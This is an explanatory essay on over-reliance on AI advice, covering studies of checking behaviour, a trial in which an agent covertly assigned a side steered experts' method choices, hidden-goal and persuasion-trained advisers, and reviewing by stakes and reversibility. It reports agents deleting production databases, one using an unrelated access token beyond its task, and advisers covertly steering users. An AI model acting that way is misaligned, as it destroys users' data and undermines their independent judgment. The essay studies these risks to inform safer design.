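Shaw and Nave accept that surrender can be rational, because deferring to a better system is sometimes the best policy. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue more generally that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. A simple version of the idea is that a check is worth making when

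*q* × *d* × *L* > *c*,

where *q* is the chance that the answer is wrong, *d* the chance that a check would reveal the error, *L* the loss it would prevent and *c* the cost of checking. Suppose a check costs 50 cents of someone's time and always finds an error, and the AI is wrong once in 20 answers. If an error costs 5 euros, checking saves 25 cents on average, so she should skip it. If an error costs 20 euros, it saves a euro and she should check.

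Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this account in five studies with 731 people, who had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. Some participants also saw the AI's proposed path drawn on the maze, and when the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall. The drawn path reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, because following a line was much less work than solving the maze, but not in small mazes, which people could easily solve themselves. Written directions such as "left, up, right" took more effort to follow and didn't help.

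When the path through the maze turned blue after it crossed a wall, none of the 15 people in that condition accepted a wrong answer. Raising the bonus from 1 cent to 50 cents per maze also reduced over-reliance. Whether people accept wrong answers therefore depends on the circumstances, and designers who make errors easy to see can expect people to reject them.

On this account, polished writing could still matter even when people weigh costs and benefits correctly, because they have to estimate *q*. Suppose the AI is wrong once in five answers, an error costs 5 euros, and checking an answer costs 50 cents. Checking would save a euro on average, so it is worth doing. But if smooth writing makes the user think that the AI is wrong only once in 20 answers, she will expect checking to save only 25 cents and will skip it.

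Paid participants in Marcoccia and colleagues' Study 2 could decline to answer with no effort, and answering paid off on average only if they had a better than even chance of being right. Those with AI declined 2% of the time and were right 17% of the time, with an average confidence of 73.5 out of 100. Saving effort can't explain this, because people who skip checks only to save effort should still have a realistic idea of how often the AI is wrong, and should avoid a bad answer when doing so takes no effort. The participants must have misjudged the answers.

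Their mistake may have come from the answers' confident wording or from good past experience with chatbots. The study didn't vary the wording, so its results can't separate the two. Steyvers and colleagues found better evidence that style itself misleads, since longer text raised people's confidence without making them any better at spotting errors.

In a cleaner test, researchers would tell everyone how often the AI is right, show some people a plain answer and others a polished version of it, and let both groups buy a perfect check at various prices. If only costs and benefits matter, the number of checks people buy should depend on the price, the stakes and the AI's record. If polish misleads people, they should buy fewer checks of the polished answers at the same price. Varying only the payment for accuracy can't distinguish these explanations, because people misled by polish may also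 take more care when more money is at stake. The study by Vasconcelos and colleagues can't distinguish them either, because it used mazes and deliberately avoided features known to affect trust, such as a humanlike AI.

Both accounts are probably partly right. The maze studies show that people check more when checking is easy or pays well, and the studies of wording and length show that people misjudge how much checking an answer needs. Making checks easier would therefore help, but people also have to realise when they need to check.

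### Remedies and their costs

One possible remedy is for the model to say when it is unsure. Steyvers and colleagues estimated the effect of this by selecting, from ratings they had already collected, the cases where the model's wording matched its internal probability. In these cases, people's confidence was closer to the model's accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to the exam questions didn't become more accurate, because most of them knew too little to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Across the exam experiments, people who changed a model's answer were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

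A model's stated uncertainty is therefore most useful when people have another way to handle a doubtful question, such as looking it up, asking a colleague or leaving it open. However, people will also reject some correct answers because the model said it was unsure.

Sources let people check answers for themselves. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, adding links to bare answers reduced agreement with wrong ones by 10 percentage points and raised agreement with right ones by 6. The best format depends on how often the AI is right, and in this experiment it was right half the time. The last two columns of the table apply the experiment's rates of agreement to an AI that is right 50% or 90% of the time.

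| Shown with the answer | People follow right answers | People follow wrong answers | People's accuracy if the AI is right 50% of the time | People's accuracy if the AI is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Sources alone work best with the weaker AI, while sources and explanations together work best with the stronger one. With the stronger AI, explanations alone also beat sources alone, even though they lead people to accept more wrong answers. These projections are rough because people would probably follow a better AI more often, but they still show that the format with the least over-reliance doesn't always lead to the most right answers.

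Links to sources also added about half a minute to the time people spent on a wrong answer without an explanation, and 11 seconds to the time they spent on a right one. People opened a link in only 22 to 28% of cases, and some said that just having links made an answer more credible. Kim and colleagues used real, relevant links, so the benefit would probably be smaller with poor sources and could disappear with invented ones.

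Visible inconsistencies can warn people as well. In the same experiment, one wrong explanation included the claim that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, followed by populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, or about half. People followed wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself, but the contradictions were not randomly assigned, so the questions that had them may have differed in other ways. Software could highlight such contradictions, but only 3 of the 12 wrong explanations contained one. Even perfect highlighting would have missed the other nine, and readers might trust those more because nothing was highlighted. The blue path in the maze study has a different limitation, because a program that can detect an illegal path could simply withhold the answer.

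Making people answer first gives them something to compare with the AI's answer, but it may also make them too attached to their own. The University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* describes a study in which people gave their own judgment too much weight, as if the adviser knew more in general but not in this particular case. Most people in the film experiments probably had no firm answer to defend, so this finding need not contradict those results. Vasconcelos and colleagues also describe an earlier test of "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they get the AI's help, for example by imposing a delay. It reduced reliance on both wrong and right suggestions.

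Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on who is usually right when the person and the AI disagree. In the insurance clerk example, the AI was right in 40 of the 60 disagreements. Suppose that answering first makes the clerk side with the AI in 30% of disagreements instead of 80%, regardless of who is right. Her accuracy would fall from 66% to 56%. If the AI were right in only 20 of the 60 disagreements and she were right in the other 40, her accuracy would rise from 54% to 64%. Answering first therefore helps people who know more than the AI but hurts those who know less, unless it also helps them see which answers are wrong.

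Feedback and rewards together can help people tell a chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones. In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave told half of the 450 participants after each puzzle whether they had been right, and gave that half 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer. Among people who consulted the chatbot, the share who rejected its wrong answers rose from 20.0% to 42.3%, and the share who accepted its right ones rose from 87.6% to 92.2%. The experiment can't separate the effect of the feedback from that of the rewards, and people still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Immediate feedback requires someone to know the right answer already, so it suits training and spot checks better than everyday work.

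## How persuasive advice settles expert judgment calls

Feedback can correct people only when a question has a right answer, and many expert decisions don't have one. An economist evaluating a training scheme must choose whether to measure wages or employment, and an equally competent colleague might choose differently. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which coin flips decided which options an AI agent would favour, and the experts usually chose those options. This casts doubt on the common assumption, described in the paper, that experts who give their work to an agent still make these choices themselves.

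### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what effect something had, to evaluate a farm advisory service for a fictional agricultural cooperative. The cooperative's board wanted the service to raise productivity by about 3 to 4%, according to *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese news report on the trial. Each practitioner worked with Claude Code, then submitted an estimate, a confidence interval and a recommendation to extend the service to every farm or end it.

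Farms had chosen whether to join, so the analysts had to settle several questions of method, each with two defensible options, before they could estimate anything. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists these questions along with the final recommendation.

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Yield per unit of operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
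| How to compare farms | Levels adjustment | Difference-in-differences |
| Which farms to assess | The full membership | Enrolled farms only |
| How to weight farms | By production | Equally |
| What to recommend | End the service | Extend it to all farms |

Levels adjustment compares farms that joined with similar farms that didn't, while difference-in-differences compares how much the two groups changed over time.

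Any of these choices could reverse the recommendation. Suppose the service raises crop yield per hectare by 5%, but farms that follow its advice spend 4% more. The service easily meets the board's target if productivity is measured per hectare, but fails if it is measured per euro of cost, because productivity then rises by only about 1%. Or suppose that small farms make up 80% of the members but produce 20% of the crop, and that their yields rise by 6% while those of large farms rise by 1%. The average farm's yield then rises by 5%, but the cooperative's total output grows by only 2%.

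For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip selected one option, and hidden instructions told the agent to argue for it. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article on the trial, explains that the agent also had to stay honest, leave the data alone and change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts knew nothing about this arrangement. Analysts and agents may prefer the same methods, so without the coin flips, agreement between them would not be evidence of influence.

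### What the agent's side changed

On the four questions of method, the analysts chose the agent's side 86% of the time. If the agent had no influence, they would have matched it 50% of the time by luck. If it settled a share *s* of the decisions and had no effect on the others, the analysts would have matched it in

*s* + (1 − *s*) ÷ 2

of all cases. Setting this equal to 86% gives *s* = 72%. That agrees with the estimate by Herdağdelen and colleagues that analysts were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when their agent favoured it. The analysts kept formal authority over every choice, but in nearly three quarters of them the coin flip decided the outcome.

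When the agent disagreed with an analyst who had already taken a side, the analyst switched 60% of the time. Disagreement raised the chance of switching by 53 percentage points, which implies that analysts switched about 7% of the time when the agent agreed with them.

Often, though, the analyst had no view to change. KIberblick reports that the agent stated its position first in 77% of decisions, and that in 39% the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Some of the 86% may therefore reflect people accepting a default rather than being persuaded. The agent rarely explained why a competent expert might choose the other option.

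The agent's effect on the final recommendation was less clear. Analysts were 17 points more likely to make a recommendation if the agent favoured it, but a trial like this one would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time even if the agent's side made no difference (p = 0.069). The agent's side also raised by 23 points the chance that analysts would recommend a policy at odds with their own estimate (p = 0.110). Each analyst made only one recommendation but four choices of method, so the trial was much better at detecting effects on method.

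The agent may not have needed to argue for a recommendation. Once an analyst had accepted its choice of measure, method, farms and weighting, comparing the resulting estimate with the board's target would largely settle the recommendation. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the recommendations from only the sides the agent took on the four questions of method, compared with 61% from always guessing the more common recommendation. The 82% is a rough figure because the 50 analysts were spread over 16 possible combinations of sides, but it is plausible that the agent influenced recommendations through these choices of method.

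### What the analysts said afterwards

The analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. None suspected that anyone had told the agent which side to take. Those who had followed the agent every time were as confident in their recommendation as everyone else.

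These answers don't prove that the analysts were deceiving themselves. People who justify a choice normally give their reasons without saying where they heard them. A doctor who explains a prescription doesn't usually credit the colleague who first told her about the drug. If an analyst was convinced by a good argument, she can honestly offer it as her own reason. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were convinced or just went along.

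The answers do show that an organisation can't find out how much an AI agent influenced a decision by asking the person who made it. The same problem exists without AI. In an experiment described in The Transmitter, researchers gave estate agents listings with manipulated asking prices. The prices affected the estate agents as heavily as they did students. The students admitted this, while the estate agents mostly denied it and pointed to the property and their own judgment.

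Expertise did little to protect participants from the agent's influence in Anthropic's trial either. According to IT之家, research experience, education, self-rated skill and trust in AI did not reliably reduce that influence, though the sample of 50 was too small to rule out modest differences.

Experts can also defer too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and so gained nothing from them on average. One possible reason for the difference is that radiologists also read the scans themselves, while the analysts in the trial worked with the agent on the whole analysis and often heard its opinion before forming their own.

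### Fewer serious flaws, but not a randomised comparison

The agent also seems to have improved the work in ways reviewers can check. IT之家 reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time fell from 90 minutes to 65.

The coin flips decided only which side the agent took, so this comparison was not randomized. All 50 analysts in the trial had an agent, and the people who worked without one were a separate group who may have differed in skill or motivation. Only a large difference could explain a gap of 49 points, so the agent probably did prevent many errors. But the evidence for that benefit is weaker than the evidence that the agent influenced the analysts' choices.

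*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma et al., 2026), another small study, reports on 20 professionals who used the same agent for the same data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often completed less and spent their time breaking the task down and examining the agent's output. The study did not randomise how much people delegated, so the invalid solutions may reflect weaker analysts delegating more.

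Both results can be true, because an agent may reduce errors on average while the people who rely on it most make more errors than its other users. The participants' backgrounds also matter, since those in Anthropic's trial were all trained in the method they were using, while expertise varied in the hiring test.

### How far the trial's result applies

The main limitation is that the agent had instructions to take a side. Without them, it might mention alternatives more often, and analysts would then probably follow it less than 86% of the time. It would still have preferences. KIberblick reports that without an assigned side, the agent picked the same five options in 91% of runs. That result doesn't show how hard the agent would argue for its choice with a person.

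The trial also used a single task with synthetic data. The analysts knew statistics but not farming, and nearly a third had worked in analysis for two years or less. An agricultural economist with ten years at the cooperative might have resisted the advice more, at least on how to measure productivity, and so might someone whose reputation depended on the recommendation.

The researchers registered their plan for analysing the data only after the first 17 analysts had started. Registering a plan in advance prevents researchers from trying several analyses and reporting the one that works best. The late registration is a minor concern for the 72-point effect, which is too large to come from selective analysis, but it matters more for the borderline results on the recommendation.

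Anthropic also makes the agent it tested. That is a reason to treat the figures on flaws and speed, which favor its product, with more caution than the finding that the product sways experts.

### Whether it is wrong to follow when every option is defensible

By the usual definition, the analysts did not over-rely on the agent, because neither option was wrong. If two methods are equally good, choosing between them by coin flip doesn't reduce accuracy. The analysts' own choices might have been almost as arbitrary, since people often use whichever method their supervisor taught them. Taking the agent's suggestion on such a question can free up time for questions that have a right answer.

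But two defensible options may not suit the client equally well. If the cooperative's members are short of cash, they probably care more about yield per euro than yield per hectare, and an analyst who knows this has a reason to choose it. If she lets the agent choose, that knowledge goes unused. The analysts in the trial had little such knowledge because the cooperative was fictional, but most experts with real clients have some.

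Deference also gives power to whoever shapes the agent's preferences. If the firm that sells the advisory service also supplied the cooperative's AI agent, it could have the agent favour the four methods that make the service look best. The agent could do this without saying anything false, so a reviewer looking for mistakes would find none. Turner makes the related point that an analysis can have correct code and calculations and still depend heavily on choices its author barely considered.

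The board also pays the analyst for an independent expert judgment, and it is likely to take her signature as evidence that she has considered the matter, even if she hasn't.

Following the agent therefore seems harmless when the recommendation would be the same either way, or when the analyst tells the board that it depends on the method. The mistake is presenting a recommendation as a considered judgment without knowing that another reasonable measure of productivity would have reversed it.

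### Why separate reviews may agree

The trial assigned the agents' preferences by coin flip, so different analysts had agents with different preferences. In ordinary use, everyone who uses the same model gets an agent with roughly the same preferences, so separate reviews can agree because of those shared preferences rather than the merits of the case.

Disagreement between analysts is useful because it reveals uncertainty. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues gave 29 teams the same football data and asked whether referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The 29 results together showed that the answer depended partly on the method. If all the teams had taken their methods from the same agent, they might have agreed, which would have made the uncertainty much harder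 to see without reducing it.

Suppose experts are evenly split on a judgment call and an organisation asks three of them to review it separately. If they decide independently, all three will agree 25% of the time. If each consults the same model and follows it 86% of the time, all three will agree in

0.86³ + 0.14³ = 64%

of cases. A manager who receives three matching reports will reasonably conclude that the question wasn't close, although it was. The 86% comes from an agent with instructions to take a side, so the effect may be smaller in practice. But if the manager also uses the model to review the reports, she will have even less chance of noticing.

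Courts have a particular reason to worry about this, because they rely on opposing experts to expose each other's assumptions. Balisagar (2026) points out in *The Damages Expert’s New Blind Spot?* that English law's duty of independence developed to stop experts from favouring the party that pays them. The duty does not address opposing experts who both lean towards the same AI model's advice. Herdağdelen and colleagues raise a similar concern about AI safety research, where a model's preferences could settle choices in studies meant to evaluate models.

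Using models from different companies would help only if the models' preferences differ on the question at hand. An organisation can test this by giving each model the same task several times and comparing the choices.

### Persuasion without a duty to be honest

The agent in the trial swayed experts while arguing honestly. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports how persuasive models can become when developers aim for persuasion. In three experiments with 76,977 people, 19 language models argued about 707 political issues. Additional training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and changes to their instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. A 51% increase would turn an 8-point shift in someone's opinion, on a 100-point scale, into a shift of about 12 points.

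These methods mattered more than using larger models or tailoring arguments to the individual. A model's persuasiveness therefore depends heavily on its developer's or operator's choices, so a buyer can't judge it from the model's general capability.

Hackenburg and colleagues also checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims and found that the methods which made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The false claims themselves may not have persuaded people, because the methods worked by getting models to present a lot of information quickly, and a model that packs more claims into an argument may make more mistakes. Either way, someone who judges advice by how convincing it is will tend to favour less accurate models. The participants were forming political opinions rather than doing professional work, so the effect may differ in size for experts.

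User satisfaction is poor evidence that an AI adviser is acting in the user's interest, because people may not notice when it works against them. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) summarises an experiment in which 233 people made everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend. Each decision had one best option and three worse ones. Some of the AI advisers had a hidden goal of promoting a worse option, and they multiplied people's odds of preferring one by about 5 to 8. In the emotional scenarios, 86.5% of participants called one of these advisers helpful, compared with 87.2% for a neutral adviser.

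### When people ask the model to judge

The analysts in Anthropic's trial thought they were making their own decisions, but some people knowingly ask a model to decide for them, including on questions about their own values. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from Anthropic's consumer chat product for "situational disempowerment potential", meaning a risk that the conversation would lead someone to see reality in a distorted way, make value judgments that aren't authentically theirs or act against their own values.

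In some conversations, the model made definitive moral judgments about people based only on the user's account. In others, it wrote complete personal messages that users appeared to send word for word. For example, a man might describe an argument with his brother. The model tells him that his brother is manipulative and drafts a letter ending the relationship, which he sends. Although he formally makes every decision, the model supplies the judgment and the words.

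Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but conversations with disempowerment potential became more common over time. Users also rated these conversations higher than others, so developers who train a model to earn high ratings could also be training it to make people's decisions for them.

Users may have rated these conversations highly because the AI helped them. Someone who can't find the words for an apology may be grateful for a draft that says exactly what he means. Sharma and colleagues measured the potential for harm rather than harm itself, and they couldn't tell from conversation logs whether a user later regretted the message. Still, high ratings are weak evidence that a user was right to hand over the choice, since people usually rate a conversation before they have seen its consequences.

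### Arguing both sides and asking first

Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could make the best case for each option, or ask for the expert's view before giving their own. The trial varied only which side the agent took, so it didn't test either remedy.

In the trial, analysts mostly heard one side and often didn't ask for the other. An agent that argued both sides would address this problem, and would at least tell analysts that they were facing a judgment call. But it would still choose which arguments to include and how well to present them, so it could make a weaker case for the option it favors less. And an analyst who has read two good arguments may simply ask the agent which option it would pick. Researchers could test this remedy by repeating the trial with an agent that argues both sides and checking how well the coin flips still predict analysts' choices.

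Stating a view before hearing the agent's advice may help a little. In the trial, the side the agent took shifted analysts' choices by 72 points overall, but by 53 points among those who had already taken a position. The benefit of asking everyone for a view first could be smaller than this gap, because people who volunteer a view probably hold it more firmly than people who give one only when a program prompts them.

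Asking first also risks the opposite, that the agent will just agree. The Scholarly Kitchen's *When Your AI Knows You Too Well* (2026) describes a study that used two weeks of conversations from 38 people to compare models with and without information about the user. Models often agreed with users more when they had this information, although one model showed no significant change. If an agent agreed with every reviewer, the reviewers would still differ, but each would hear better arguments for the opinion she already held and feel surer of it.

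People can avoid some of this by following KIberblick's advice to note which way they lean before they write a prompt, and then ask for the best argument against that choice. If the analyst keeps the note to herself and asks for the best case for each option, the agent can't adjust its answer to please her. She can also compare the note with what she finally signed.

None of this is practical for every small choice an agent makes in an hour, so the analyst needs to know which choices change the conclusion. For the farm cooperative, four choices with two options each give 16 analyses, and an agent can quickly run them all, which statisticians call a multiverse analysis. If all 16 support extending the service, it hardly matters who chose the method. If the answer depends on how productivity is measured, the analyst should think about that choice herself or take it to the board.

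## Stakes and reversibility

An analyst who can't examine every choice an agent makes should look hardest at the ones where a mistake would cause the greatest loss. That loss depends on how much harm the mistake would do and how much of the harm someone could undo, so the analyst should consider stakes and reversibility together when estimating the expected loss from an error.

### Higher stakes multiply both sides' losses

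High stakes alone don't justify keeping a decision with a human. Suppose an accounts clerk wrongly approves 3% of invoices and an AI model wrongly approves 1%. If a wrong approval costs 500 euros, the clerk's errors cost an average of 15 euros per invoice and the model's cost 5, so using the clerk costs the company an extra 10 euros per invoice. If a wrong approval costs 20,000 euros, the averages are 600 and 200, and the extra cost rises to 400 euros per invoice.

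Higher stakes can favour the clerk only if they make her err less often, or if her errors do less harm than the model's. People often take more care when more money depends on it. If double-checking large invoices cuts the clerk's error rate on them to 0.5%, her errors cost an average of 100 euros per invoice, half as much as the model's. But a company can also lower the model's error rate, for example by running it several times and comparing the answers, so it should measure both error rates on large invoices. It should also measure the size of the errors, because fewer errors can still cost more if each one is larger.

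### When a review pays for itself

Higher stakes do increase how much it is worth spending to catch errors, whoever makes them. Say the company lets the model approve invoices and considers having a person review each one. A review costs 20 euros of her time and catches half of the model's errors, though real reviewers may catch far fewer. On invoices where an error costs 500 euros, the review saves an average of

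0.01 × 0.5 × 500 = 2.50 euros,

so it isn't worth doing. Where an error costs 20,000 euros, it saves 100 euros and is clearly worthwhile. The break-even point is an error that costs 4,000 euros.

This calculation assumes that every error the reviewer doesn't catch costs the full amount. In practice, many suppliers return an overpayment if someone notices it soon enough. If the company would notice 90% of the errors in time and fully undo them without any review, reviewing prevents a loss only in the other 10%. For the larger invoices, the saving falls to

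0.01 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 20,000 = 10 euros,

and the review no longer pays. It would now take an error costing more than 40,000 euros to justify it.

The earlier condition for when a check is worth making, *q* × *d* × *L* > *c*, needs only one more factor to cover this. If *r* is the share of errors that someone would undo anyway, the review is worthwhile when

*q* × *d* × (1 − *r*) × *L* > *c*.

The formula leaves out the cost of undoing an error, which is seldom zero. If each recovered payment costs the company 3,000 euros in legal fees and staff time, the review saves 0.01 × 0.5 × (0.1 × 20,000 + 0.9 × 3,000) = 23.50 euros, which is again more than the review costs.

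It also assumes that the reviewer catches errors that no one would later undo as reliably as those that someone would. She may well be worse at catching the first kind, because whatever makes an error hard to notice later probably makes it hard for her to notice too. If she catches only duplicate payments that the supplier would have returned anyway, she saves the company nothing. Even if she caught every error that no one would otherwise undo, she would save 0.01 × 0.1 × 20,000 = 20 euros, which just covers her time. She should therefore look mainly for errors that no one else would notice in time, such as a payment to a fraudster who empties the account within hours.

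### How sure an agent should be before it acts

A company doesn't need to review every invoice if the model can tell which ones it is unsure about. C. K. Chow worked out the best policy for such cases in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), a paper on pattern recognition. A machine that reads printed characters, for example, can either classify a character or "reject" it and leave it to a person. Suppose a misreading costs *L*, a rejection costs *c* and a correct reading costs nothing. If the machine's best guess is right with probability *p*, acting on it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*L*. The machine should therefore act only when that is no more than *c*, or in other words when

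*p* ≥ 1 − *c*/*L*.

If referring an invoice to a person costs 20 euros and a wrong approval would cost 500, the model should approve the invoice only when the estimated chance of error is 4% or less. If a wrong approval would cost 20,000 euros, the limit falls to 0.1%.

Chow also showed how many errors each extra rejection prevents. With a confidence threshold of 96%, the cases just above it have a 4% chance of being wrong, so rejecting 100 more of them prevents about four errors. With a threshold of 99.9%, preventing one error takes about 1,000 more rejections.

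In this simple form, the rule treats the person who handles the rejected cases as infallible, or at least as someone whose errors don't become more expensive when the stakes rise. If she errs with probability *h*, and her errors cost as much as the model's, referring a case costs *c* + *hL*. The model should then refer a case only when

1 − *p* > *h* + *c*/*L*.

The clerk errs in 3% of cases, so the model should act if it is at least 93% sure when an error costs 500 euros, and at least 96.9% sure when an error costs 20,000. Higher stakes justify more referrals, but the threshold never exceeds 97%, because a model that is surer than that is more likely to be right than the clerk.

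Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, apply a similar idea to AI agents. They define a "delegation envelope" as the set of actions that an agent may take without asking. An action falls inside the envelope if the agent has understood the request, relied on acceptable evidence, used a permitted method and stayed within its authority. Since nobody can be certain of all this, they set a required probability that all four conditions hold, and this probability must never fall as the action becomes more severe:

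Pr(all four conditions hold) ≥ α(*R*),

where *R* is the severity of the action and α is the required confidence.

In their example, an employee's trip has to change because a meeting has moved. The AI agent may hold a fare without approval if the flight is domestic, is in the same cabin and costs at most 200 more, but it needs approval to change an international booking. In several of their other examples, an agent may also take a step that is easy to undo but not one that is hard to undo. For instance, it may disconnect a compromised computer from the network but not delete the computer's data.

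Unlike Chow's rule, the envelope covers the risk that an agent acts without authority. An agent can find the right flight and still have no authority to buy it. Armesto and Kolb don't specify how high the required confidence should be, only that it shouldn't fall as severity rises. Chow's formula is one way to set the level. Armesto and Kolb's paper is a conceptual framework without experiments, and both are executives at a software company that builds related systems.

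A series of steps can be unacceptable even if each step is allowed. For example, an agent might have permission to draft a payment and permission to approve one, but not to do both for the same payment. Small risks also add up. An agent with a 99.9% chance of getting each of 50 steps right has only about a 95% chance of getting them all right, if errors at different steps are independent. A company that sets a risk threshold for each step may therefore accept much more risk than it intended.

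Both approaches require an agent to accurately estimate how likely it is to be right and to hold back when the stakes warrant it. Current agents may not do this reliably.

### Uncertain error rates and repeated errors

A company must see about 3,000 decisions without an error to be 95% confident that a model errs less than 0.1% of the time. After 100 such decisions, the true error rate could still plausibly be 3%. If each error costs 20,000 euros, an error rate of 0.1% costs 20 euros per decision on average, and a rate of 3% costs 600.

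For a single decision, this uncertainty doesn't matter to a company that cares only about its average loss. Suppose a model's error rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%. The chance that it gets the next invoice wrong is 1%, the same as for a model known to err 1% of the time. Over 10,000 invoices, though, the model with the known rate will make about 100 errors, while the other will make about 10 or about 190. A company that could absorb 100 errors but not 190 has good reason to prefer the model with the known rate.

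Uncertainty is also a reason to start small. If the company carefully audits the first 500 invoices, it will probably find about nine or ten errors if the rate is 1.9% and none if it is 0.1%. It can then decide about the other 9,500 with much better information.

Errors that repeat across many cases can be riskier than unrelated errors, even when the average error rate is the same. For example, two models might each get 1% of a company's 10,000 invoices wrong on average, with each error costing 500 euros. The first makes unrelated errors, so it will almost certainly get about 100 invoices wrong and cost the company about 50,000 euros. The second normally makes no errors, but there is a 1% chance that a software update will make it misread every invoice, which would cost 5 million euros and might bankrupt the company.

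Even a weak connection between errors makes a large difference. If *n* is the number of cases, *q* the error rate and ρ the correlation between errors in any two cases, the standard deviation of the number of errors is

√(*n* × *q* × (1 − *q*) × (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)).

For 10,000 invoices and an error rate of 1%, the standard deviation of the number of errors is about 10 if errors are independent and about 100 if the correlation between any two invoices' errors is just 0.01.

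Repetition can also make errors harder to undo. A finance team that can reclaim five wrong payments a week can't reclaim 5,000 before some of the recipients have spent the money. But an error that affects every case is easy to spot, and one correction may fix them all. The best protection against this kind of error is therefore to release a model or an update in stages. The company could process 100 invoices and check ten of them before continuing. Reviewing all 10,000 would cost 200,000 euros and, if every invoice is wrong, would show little more than the first ten did.

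### What it takes to undo an error

Few errors are completely reversible or completely irreversible. It matters how long an error takes to undo, how soon someone has to start, how much the correction costs, and who bears the loss in the meantime. A bank can unfreeze an account in a minute, but a customer who missed her rent because of the freeze may have lost her flat. Even among data deletions, several recent incidents were less final than they first appeared.

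On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental firms use to manage bookings. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (Crane) gives the founder's account. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had a problem with its login credentials during routine work in a test environment and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It used an access token it found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know it also allowed deletions. The deletion took nine seconds and erased the backups too, because they were stored in the same volume.

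The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the firms had no record of them. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, the hosting company, Railway, still couldn't say whether it could recover the rest.

Railway recovered the deleted data after a few days, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) quotes the founder's confirmation of 27 April. But the recovery couldn't undo Saturday's disruption to the rental firms. They bore much of the loss, although they had not delegated anything to the agent and probably didn't know it existed.

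In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that a customer who deleted a volume through the company's website had 48 hours to undo it, while a program that sent the same command directly deleted the volume immediately. Whether the deletion was reversible therefore depended on how the agent carried it out. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay for programs too. Crane stresses that PocketOS was using a flagship model and had given it explicit safety rules. A better model might have avoided the mistake, but a 48-hour delay would have limited the damage from any model or a careless employee.

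Two months earlier, Alexey Grigorev, who runs an online platform for data courses, lost 2.5 years of students' homework and projects for a day. He explains how in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. He was using Claude Code to set up a new website with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure based on a file listing what already exists. That file was on his old computer, so Terraform treated the infrastructure as missing and began to create duplicates.

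Grigorev stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old file to his new computer. The agent loaded the file, which listed the real course platform, and then told Terraform to delete everything on the list. Grigorev saw that it was about to do this and let it continue because he thought the command covered only the duplicates.

The automatic backups disappeared along with the database. Amazon, which hosted the platform, found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see from his own account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. To get faster help, he had to upgrade his support plan, which added about 10% to his cloud bill. Against Claude's advice, he had combined the two projects to save 5 to 10 dollars a month.

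The danger in both cases came from what the agent had permission to do, and had little to do with the importance of its task. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes a similar case from November 2026, in which Claude was given a low-stakes task and deleted a year of lecture notes belonging to William Baude of the University of Chicago. Anyone estimating the stakes of using an agent should therefore consider the worst it could do with the access it has. Often the easiest way to lower the stakes is to give it less access.

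Baude recovered the files through Dropbox, which keeps copies online. The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025) describes a photographer in Greece who reported that Google's coding agent had wiped a whole drive and bypassed the Recycle Bin, which made recovery impossible. The article relies on his account alone. None of these cases shows how often agents delete data by mistake, because routine successes and minor losses don't make the news.

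People can be wrong about whether they can undo an error. PocketOS had backups in the wrong place, and Grigorev had never fully tested whether he could restore his. He now keeps separate backups, and every night a program restores the latest one to a new database and checks that it works. These tests give him evidence for the value of *r* in the review formula, which he had previously assumed.

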